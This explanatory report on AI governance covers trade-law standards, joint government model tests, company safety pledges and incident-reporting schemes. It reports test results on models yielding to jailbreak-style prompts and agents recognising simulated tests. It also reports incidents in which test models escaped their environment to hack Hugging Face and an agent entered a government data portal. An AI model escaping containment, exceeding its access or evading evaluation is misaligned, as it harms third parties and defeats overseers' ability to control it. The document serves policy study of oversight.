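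The WTO's food-safety agreement goes further and names the standard-setter, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the UN's food and health agencies. Panels presume that food-safety measures that conform to Codex standards are lawful. Governments can set stricter measures, but they need a scientific justification or a risk assessment.

Codex food standards had been voluntary for three decades when the World Trade Organization's Sanitary and Phytosanitary Agreement came into force in January 1995. The agreement gave the standards new legal weight, which made them more contentious. That July, the Codex Commission adopted limits for growth hormones in beef by only 33 votes to 29, against European opposition. AI standards bodies could expect similar disputes if their standards acquired the same status.

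#### The EC-Sardines case

Peru exported a Pacific fish, *Sardinops sagax*, that a Codex standard allowed sellers to call sardines if they added a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". A 1989 European regulation reserved the name for a different species, *Sardina pilchardus*. Peru brought a WTO case in 2001. A panel and then the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, ruled in 2002 on four main questions:

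1. **Was the European rule a technical regulation?** Yes, because it was mandatory and laid down characteristics for an identifiable product.
2. **Was the Codex text a relevant international standard?** Yes, because it covered the same product. Europe argued that only a standard adopted by consensus should count, but lost on this point.
3. **Had Europe used the standard as a basis?** No, because its rule contradicted the standard.
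4. **Was the standard ineffective or inappropriate for Europe's aims?** The panel said Europe had to prove this. The Appellate Body disagreed and put the burden on Peru to show that the standard was effective and appropriate, but found that Peru had done so. The evidence did not show that European consumers connected the word "sardines" only with the European species.

Europe lost, and in 2003 it changed its regulation to let sellers use the name with a qualifier.

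Suppose a country requires outside safety tests for robots that run on advanced AI, while the international standard requires only an assessment by the manufacturer. An exporting country could complain, but under the ruling on the burden of proof, it would have to show that self-assessment achieves the importing country's safety aim. That would be difficult with a standard as general as ISO/IEC 42001. So Article 2.4 is not much of a threat to strict AI laws at present, though it could become one if SC 42 adopted detailed but lenient product standards.

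In a later case, on tuna labels, the WTO ruled in 2012 that an international standardising body must be open to all WTO members. ISO and IEC would probably qualify, but an invitation-only group of AI institutes probably would not. Enforcement has also weakened. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore avoid a binding result by appealing, unless both sides have joined a substitute arbitration system. The EU and China have joined it, but the United States has not.

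#### AI sold as a service

Article 2.4 covers goods, so it applies to AI inside a car, a toy or a medical scanner. Most people use frontier models over the internet, which looks much more like buying a service. Services fall under a separate WTO agreement, whose corresponding provision is far weaker. It applies only in sectors that a country has agreed to open, and panels must take account of international standards that the country applies. A government that has never used ISO/IEC 42001 would face almost no pressure from this provision to start.

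Models that anyone can download are harder to classify, because WTO members have never settled whether software delivered electronically is a good or a service. A single law can also cover both goods and services. The EU notified its AI Act to the WTO as a possible technical barrier to trade in 2021, which suggests it expected at least part of the Act to count as product regulation. However, a standard for a chatbot or coding agent reached through a developer's servers is much more likely to become binding through a purchasing contract or a domestic law than through WTO rules.

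### Why banking standards spread without legal force

The Basel Committee's capital standards have spread without the backing of trade law, even though they have no legal force of their own. Among other things, they call for banks to have common equity of at least 4.5% of their risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5%.

Countries adopt the Basel Committee's standards largely because of who sits on the Committee. Its members are 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, and most of them write or enforce the banking rules at home, so the official who accepts a rule in Basel often works for the agency that will adopt it. Banks with international business also want their home country to follow the standards, because foreign supervisors, lenders and credit-rating agencies may otherwise treat them as riskier. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also assess countries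 against the Committee's principles for supervision.

To check adoption, the Basel Committee publishes a table of which rules each member has put in force and sends experts from other members to compare the national rules with the Basel standard. These teams give one of four grades, from compliant to non-compliant. In 2014 a team graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade. The EU faced no penalty and has kept some of its departures from the standard.

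Adoption has stalled on the last part of the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The Committee agreed this package in 2017 to take effect in 2022, then delayed it by a year because of the pandemic. By mid-2025, roughly 70% of member jurisdictions had it in force. American regulators proposed in 2023 to raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. After fierce lobbying, they cut the increase to about 9% for the biggest banks, but adopted neither version. In 2026 they started again with a much milder plan. Britain postponed its rules to January 2027 to see what the United States would do, and the EU delayed the part on trading risks for similar reasons. Countries had joined the system partly because they feared putting their own banks at a disadvantage, and others waited for the same reason once the United States, the largest market, hesitated.

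Few AI standards are set by the regulators who would enforce them or backed by pressure from lenders. The national bodies that vote on ISO/IEC 42001 do not regulate AI, and neither do most government institutes that test models. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it takes part in international testing and also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. No lender yet charges AI developers more because their home country ignores a standard.

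### The joint tests of AI models

Government institutes have worked on the measurement problem that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the Network changed its name and narrowed its mandate to measurement after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The Network has published three joint tests, all meant to improve testing methods rather than to judge the models.

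#### One model, three teams

In the first test, in autumn 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the scores. GSM8K, the mathematics test, contains school word problems. SQuAD2.0, the reading test, includes questions whose answers are not in the text, and its F1 score penalises both wrong and missing answers.

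| Team | Mathematics, % correct | Reading, F1 score | Prompt for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions |
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |

All three teams thought they were running much the same mathematics test, but their first results differed by up to 6.5 points. After sharing code and transcripts, they traced the gap to how the software extracted the model's answer and how long an answer it allowed. Once they fixed this, the gap fell to 1.6 points. Reading scores differed by more than nine points because the teams had deliberately written different prompts. A regulator with a pass mark of 80 would have passed the model on the American result and failed it on the other two.

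#### Ten languages

In February 2025 Singapore led a test of whether AI models' safeguards hold in languages other than English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried them on Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Japanese and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards mostly worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against attempts to trick the model.

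A third model also graded the answers, and in six of the ten languages its grades differed from the human reviewers' grades more than 5% of the time. The rate reached 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Often the tested model had opened with a warning and then given harmful information, and the grading model rated the answer as safe because of the warning. An institute that relied on these automated grades could therefore overestimate safety, by different amounts in different languages.

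Another problem is that a translated prompt may not test the same thing as the original. Canadian researchers translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by Canadian law and the culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts about malicious uses no longer made sense as tests.

#### AI agents

The third test, in July 2025, covered agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The United States did not take part. In the Singapore-led strand, two models faced 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% and 23%, far below those in the chat test. The models and tasks were different, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. The scoring rules also counted some technical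 errors on harmless tasks as fails, and such errors were common, so a low pass rate partly reflects the models' limited ability to complete tasks.

Automated judges did worse here too, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Some agents also identified their setting as a simulation. One created a false identity as instructed but added a warning that such exercises should be used responsibly.

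The United Kingdom led a cybersecurity strand in which institutes ran two other models on 119 hacking exercises and varied one setting at a time. Changing the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference. More randomness in the output hurt one model's performance but not the other's. Doubling the amount of text that an agent could process barely helped, even though one model had hit the original limit on about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder benchmark. The choice of benchmark affected results most. Chance also played a part, since on the easier benchmark about half the exercises had both successes and failures across ten attempts by the same model. Running more than five attempts did little to reduce uncertainty about the success rate.

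In the first test, in 2024, the teams had separate software and scoring, whereas the cybersecurity teams began by agreeing on a common setup. This may help explain why small differences had large effects in the first test but not in the cybersecurity one. Also, a limit on length matters only when it stops a model from finishing something it could otherwise do. In practice, it makes sense to share code and scoring rules first, run each test several times, and deal with the remaining settings afterwards.

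#### From joint tests to guidance

The Network drew on its members' work for its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document recommends that evaluators score outputs the same way whenever they compare models. Prompts and settings can vary if the aim is to find each model's best performance, since a prompt that works badly with one model is a poor test of its abilities. Evaluators should also check a sample of automated scores against human judgements.

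The guidance does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out the areas of testing that matter most for frontier risk: attempts to break safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, studies of how much a model helps a human do harm, and most of the special problems of testing agents. Members plan to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Earlier in the year, they had not agreed on how much detail evaluators should publish or how flexible their report templates should be, according to the institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Governments can therefore now compare benchmark scores more reliably than in 2024, but they have not agreed on a score at which a model is too dangerous to release.

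### Speed, industry influence and developing countries

AI changes a great deal in three years, and by the time SC 42 finishes a test method, developers may have solved the benchmark it uses. Defenders reply that management standards age more slowly than tests, and that ISO/IEC has faster options. A committee can adopt an outside organisation's document as a Publicly Available Specification by simple majority after an eight-week ballot. The measurement network's guidance could be published this way within months. The document would last at most six years, which matters little in a field that changes so quickly, but fewer countries would have had a say in it.

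Companies supply many of the experts and much of the money. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that about 55% worked for companies or consultancies, and about 9% for civil society. Companies have no vote in ISO or IEC, and most working-group experts formally serve in a personal capacity. But a multinational can place staff in several countries' delegations, while a small charity can rarely afford even one expert for three years. Excluding industry experts would make standards worse, because they know how the systems work. But like the executives who addressed the Security Council, they may not propose a limit that would stop one of their own products.

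Developing countries have a formal vote but often lack the staff to use it. About 40 of ISO's more than 170 member countries are participating members of SC 42, and only a handful of those are African. A participating member that fails to vote, or misses two meetings in a row and appoints no experts, can lose that status. Remote attendance counts and some funds pay for travel, but neither provides the staff to read and comment on hundreds of pages of drafts.

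The joint tests have a similar imbalance, with one African member out of ten. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each institute's documented role. Kenya went from reviewing Kiswahili answers in the second test to writing ten new fraud tasks in the third, but there is no record of it running a model in either. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the scoring tools. In the third test, those tools were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, is not a member.

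Canada also has no documented record of running a model, so poverty is not the whole explanation. The records cannot show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a bigger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test. The leading institutes would lose some control and probably some time, but native speakers could catch a faulty scoring tool before it produced the results.

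## Company commitments and public reporting on them

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI developers promised to set their own limits on dangerous models, as there were no international limits to follow.

Company commitments usually begin when a host government negotiates a short text with developers and announces who has accepted it. The text names actions and sometimes a deadline. Researchers, journalists or an international secretariat then compare what the companies publish with what they promised. Courts will rarely enforce such promises, so most of the pressure comes from bad publicity or from a legislature that later writes the promises into law.

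### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and lists the original signatories, which included most of the large American developers, along with Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

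In its framework, a developer sets thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explains how it chose them. It also describes the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model crosses one. "In the extreme", the signatories commit not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. They also promise to assign staff and money to the framework, report publicly on how they apply it, and explain what part outsiders play in checking it.

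Suppose a developer sets its threshold at giving a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, and tests suggest a new model can do this. The developer adds filters, tests again, and releases the model only if it judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold. The same developer has written the threshold, arranged the tests and made the final judgement. Governments and other "trusted actors" should have some input on the thresholds, but they have no veto.

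The signatories' approaches "may evolve" as the science develops, as long as the companies publish the changes and their reasons. They can withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, but they should still share it with trusted actors such as their home governments.

The official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia had also joined by 7 February 2025, bringing the total to 20 organisations. By the end of 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them Seoul signatories. The other eight signatories, including IBM and Zhipu, were not on its list.

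Three of the 12 frameworks came before the pledge, so they cannot be a result of it. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first version four days before the Seoul announcement. The other nine came afterwards. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, and xAI published a draft in the same period. Five companies are unlikely to have picked the same ten days by chance, so the deadline almost certainly affected the timing. It is harder to say whether they would eventually have written frameworks without it.

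### The New Delhi commitments

The companies that signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments in February 2026 promised much less. Nolan (2026) describes two commitments in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Companies will publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They will also improve testing in languages and cultural settings that developers have neglected, especially in developing countries.

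The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The usage findings are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the language pledge the first of its kind and attributes it to years of research and advocacy. According to Global Government Forum, the pledge allows "flexibility" in the choice of tools and methods, so companies can meet it in very different ways. In the joint tests by government institutes, automated graders were least reliable in some of the languages the pledge is meant to help. A company that used a similar grader without human checks could meet the pledge and still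 publish misleading results.

Neither commitment could delay the release of a model. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told Nolan that child safety, national security and loss of control had been urgent topics in the corridors but were missing from the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, though, called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped binding agreements would follow.

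The usage data could still be valuable, since only the companies have it. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such studies in 2025, so the commitment will have more effect if it brings in companies that have published little.

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress on the New Delhi commitments through channels such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process. The framework is based on a code of conduct that the G7 adopted in October 2023. The code lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, including testing models before and after release, investing in security, reporting on capabilities and limitations, and helping users recognise AI-generated content. At first, companies had no common way to show what they had done on these actions.

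The OECD launched a questionnaire for this purpose in February 2025. The original version has seven parts:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages risks and secures its systems
- what it discloses about its models
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it labels or traces AI-generated content
- what safety research it funds
- how its work serves wider human interests

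Organisations answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in spring 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NEC, and some very small participants, including a South Korean preparatory school. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part.

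Because the companies answer the same questions, readers can more easily see where one has said more than another. But the OECD did not verify the answers. A company that reports testing its models with outside experts may mean two days' work or six months', and readers can't tell which unless the company chooses to explain. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, in time for the first reports on the New Delhi commitments.

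### Scoring companies against their promises

Outside researchers have gone further than the OECD by scoring what companies disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, does this for an earlier set of eight commitments, which 16 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They covered matters such as outside testing, labels for AI-generated content and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Seoul signatories repeated much the same eight promises in a single paragraph.

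Wang and her colleagues divided each commitment into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company that scores zero may still have good security, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. Suppose half of all developers protect their weights well and 30% of those publish evidence of it, while the other half has nothing to publish. Out of 100 developers, 15 publish and 85 stay silent, but 35 of the silent ones have good security. Silence therefore lowers the chance that a developer is secure only from 50% to about 41%. When a company has committed to publish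 something, silence is much stronger evidence that it has not kept the commitment, because publishing is what it promised to do.

The White House commitments were also written for models more powerful than those available in mid-2023, and some signatories built no such models. A low score for one of these companies may reflect the choice of signatories more than broken promises.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 published Seoul frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Most companies had not said in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. This is a serious gap because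 the Seoul signatories had promised thresholds, although the text allows them to define thresholds in terms other than probabilities. The criteria go considerably beyond what the companies promised at Seoul, so the percentages are a better measure of the frameworks' quality than of compliance.

Both studies rely on documents, which can look better than the conduct behind them. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the July attack on Hugging Face. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises the report, which drew on internal company emails. A researcher scoring OpenAI from its public statements could not have known about those emails. Public evidence can show that a framework exists, when it changed and what it promises, but checking whether staff follow it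 requires interviews, a leak or access to records.

Publicity also works less well when the promise is vague. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 and published safety information about it weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The companies that made the commitments had promised to report publicly on their models but had set no deadline, so both positions were defensible.

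### From pledge to legal duty

Lawmakers have adopted the promise to publish a safety framework more widely than any other company commitment on AI. Within three years of the AI Seoul Summit, California, New York and the European Union will all have similar legal requirements.

| | Who is covered | What they must do | Starts | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies that signed | Publish a framework with risk thresholds | February 2025 | None |
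| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework, follow it and justify material changes | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

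The EU's duty is the least like the Seoul promise, because the AI Act requires providers to manage the risks but does not itself require them to publish a framework. In July 2025, independent experts gave the European Commission a voluntary code of practice that adds detail to the Act's requirements. Companies that sign the code write a framework, give it to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies that do not sign must show the AI Office that they comply in some other way.

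The findings at the start of SB 53 are direct evidence that voluntary practice influenced the Californian law. In them, legislators wrote that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law also shares much of its structure with the Seoul text, including thresholds, safeguards and internal governance. Most large developers had already written a framework, so a requirement to publish one was easy to meet and hard to oppose, and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

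However, legislators in California and the EU were already working on similar requirements before the Seoul summit. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, introduced three months before the summit, would have required developers to write safety protocols, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy opposition from industry. EU negotiators had agreed on the main duties for the most capable models in December 2023. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI also had safety frameworks. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies.

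It is fair to credit the Seoul commitments with spreading a practice to more companies and making it easier to write into law, but it would be a stretch to say that California or the EU regulated frontier AI because of them. New York's law adds little independent evidence because its final text closely follows California's.

A company that ignores its framework risks criticism under the Seoul commitments, whereas in California the attorney general can take it to court. But California lets companies set their own thresholds, so a company can lawfully lower its standards if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Because a developer that promises more can be fined for more, companies also have a reason to promise less. A minimum standard set by regulators would reduce that problem, but regulators would first need agreed measurements, which are still missing.

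### The White House accord

The United States has also returned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Only one government took part, so the accord isn't the product of an international forum, but it works in the same way and commits several of the companies whose cooperation an international agreement would need.

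Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that each company promised. The first is monitoring its models during training and use, for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and for attempts to break into computer systems. The second is an internal team that makes sure the monitoring works and any problems get fixed. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls, and the fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from everyone involved.

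One of the signatories did much of the drafting. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, raised the idea at a state dinner for President Xi and circulated a draft before the companies met Trump the following week. Nvidia's chief executive and administration officials helped to shape it. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting, but neither company signed the accord. Both had signed the earlier commitments at Seoul.

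The September text had no timetable, but on 3 December the White House and the six companies (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, which it owns) agreed on some deadlines. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House statement, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

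| Deadline | Promise | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How far the team can overrule product managers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls | How long the timetable may be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Whether the standards will be the same across companies |
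| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | What follows if the committee finds a failure |

The dates are an improvement, because by February anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor, but they are much less informative about the quality of the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is sensible when a developer picks and pays its own examiner. The companies that signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security accepted independent evaluation under the oversight of national authorities, which is a stronger commitment as written. Anthropic and OpenAI have now signed both texts, while Google, Meta and xAI signed only the American one.

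Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have the expertise and some motive to do this, but they cannot see inside one another's laboratories or impose penalties. Trump also called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission when he listed agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI. The commission can act against companies for deceiving consumers, which is one of the few ways a broken public promise can have legal consequences in the United States.

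Duball describes the accord as a stopgap. Congress has not agreed on a law, and Trump opposes one. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and the signatories left open the possibility of legislation. If Congress legislates, the four layers could follow the same route as the safety frameworks. The accord could also weaken the case for a law by letting opponents cite it as an alternative. Events since September have not shown which effect is stronger.

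### Speed, reach and withdrawal

The first argument for company pledges is speed. The White House accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week. The ISO/IEC 42001 standard took more than three years, and the Council of Europe's AI convention is still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature. When models change every few months, a rough pledge made now can be more useful than a precise rule that arrives after the problem has changed.

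Pledges can also cover leading AI developers before their governments reach an agreement. At Seoul, American, Chinese, French, South Korean and Emirati developers accepted the same text. No AI treaty covers frontier developers as broadly. But signing is voluntary, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's most important developers, did not sign at Seoul. A developer that stays out can put the time and money its competitors spend on safeguards into catching up with them.

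Competitive pressure is the usual explanation for why costly promises fail, and Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is a good test of that explanation. Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. Version 3 dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that the world might end up less safe if careful developers stopped while less careful ones continued. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

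It is unclear whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments. It had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, and dropping its pledge to pause unilaterally appears to conflict with that. But the commitments also allow signatories to change their approach if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did. Nobody has the authority to decide between the two readings. Anthropic drew some public criticism, but no forum suspended it or held a formal hearing.

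Anthropic's argument is reasonable. A pause by one company might achieve little, and a company that falls behind the frontier loses influence over how others behave. But the Seoul pledge was supposed to help with this problem, because all the signatories had made the same promise. If Anthropic had expected its main competitors to keep that promise, it would have had much less reason to think it would be pausing alone. Its decision suggests that even a company that takes the commitments seriously does not count on the others to honour the most demanding one.

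The promises to publish have lasted better because they are much easier to keep than a promise to pause. This fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about treaties. The promises to publish are still useful. Because Anthropic had published its earlier policy, outsiders could see precisely what it gave up and when, and Californian law now requires large developers to explain such changes. A promise to pause would need more than publication, probably a way for each company to confirm that its competitors had stopped too.

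## Incident reporting and alert channels

After an AI incident, governments and other companies need to hear about it quickly enough to protect themselves, but the developer may prefer not to tell them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began when two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government data portal, and the Australian government didn't find out until September. No international agreement required OpenAI to report either incident.

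### The parts of a reporting system

A reporting system first needs a definition of what to report. In 2024, the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. It defined an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't yet. Without a shared definition, nobody can combine reports from different countries, and a developer can pass off an embarrassing event as an ordinary bug.

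A reporting scheme also needs a severity threshold low enough that officials hear of dangers before people die, but high enough that important reports aren't lost among trivial ones. California's SB 53 sets a high threshold, listing four kinds of "critical safety incident". Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or injury. The third kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

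According to the state's assessment, the attack on Hugging Face met none of these tests (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

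Somebody must also have the duty to report, or the developer, the cloud provider and the customer may each assume that another will do it. New York's RAISE Act places the duty on frontier developers regardless of revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California also lets members of the public report, but victims' reports are less useful than developers' because a company that finds an intruder on its server often can't tell whether it was a model, or whose model it was.

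Whoever reports an incident needs to know whom to tell, and the recipient needs staff to read the reports. There must also be a deadline, and when the period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York will allow 72 hours from when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that spends six weeks deciding whether an event qualifies could therefore still meet New York's deadline. Both states require a report within 24 hours when there is imminent danger to the public.

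Whoever receives an incident report may have to pass it on to other governments, because otherwise each government will learn of a fault only when its own systems are hit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), California's officials may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, a New York report must give the incident's date, a short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The report does not have to include the victim's country.

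People who report incidents need protection. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's act has no matching whistleblower provision, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Protection goes further in aviation, where NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and other aviation staff since 1976, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days.

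Copying that for AI developers would be controversial. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Few people would want a company to escape such a suit just by reporting promptly. But a company that expects every report to become evidence against it will look less hard for incidents. A reasonable compromise is to protect the report and the employees who made it, but not the conduct it describes.

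### What exists for AI

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor has collected cases since 2023 by scanning news reports and sorting them automatically. The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs, is older and relies on public submissions that editors review. Both are useful for spotting recurring problems such as deepfake fraud, but they mostly record what journalists have already found, so they aren't alert systems. Their totals also rise when the press pays more attention to AI, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean AI has become more dangerous.

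In 2025 the OECD introduced a common reporting framework, a form with 29 criteria such as the system involved, the type of harm and its severity. Governments can build the form into their own laws, which would make reports from different countries comparable. But the framework doesn't specify who should receive reports or when they are due, and companies don't have to fill in the form.

The EU comes closest to a binding cross-border rule. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and one report covers all 27 member countries. The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. However, the definition of a serious incident again centres on actual harm, so it excludes many near misses.

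In the Paris Declaration, governments and companies called rapid alert systems "essential" and saw value in a common way of classifying incidents. They also want companies and governments to share timely information, among themselves and with each other, about serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI and other warning signs. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands contains no scale, contact list or deadline. A scale would be the easiest to add. Nuclear regulators have rated events from 1 to 7 on a common scale since around 1990, so a minister abroad can tell within minutes how serious an accident is.

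#### The US–China channel

In September 2026, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, announced a channel that would connect their governments. The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement mentions a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents but gives few details (Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving each country's models. He gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)).

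The largest gap is the lack of a defined trigger. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The threshold could be as low as a break-in by a model under test or as high as an attack on a power grid. It is also unclear whether China would have to report an incident involving a Chinese model that someone abroad had downloaded and altered. Neither government has named the office that will answer. The word "prompt" is also undefined and could mean within an hour or within a week.

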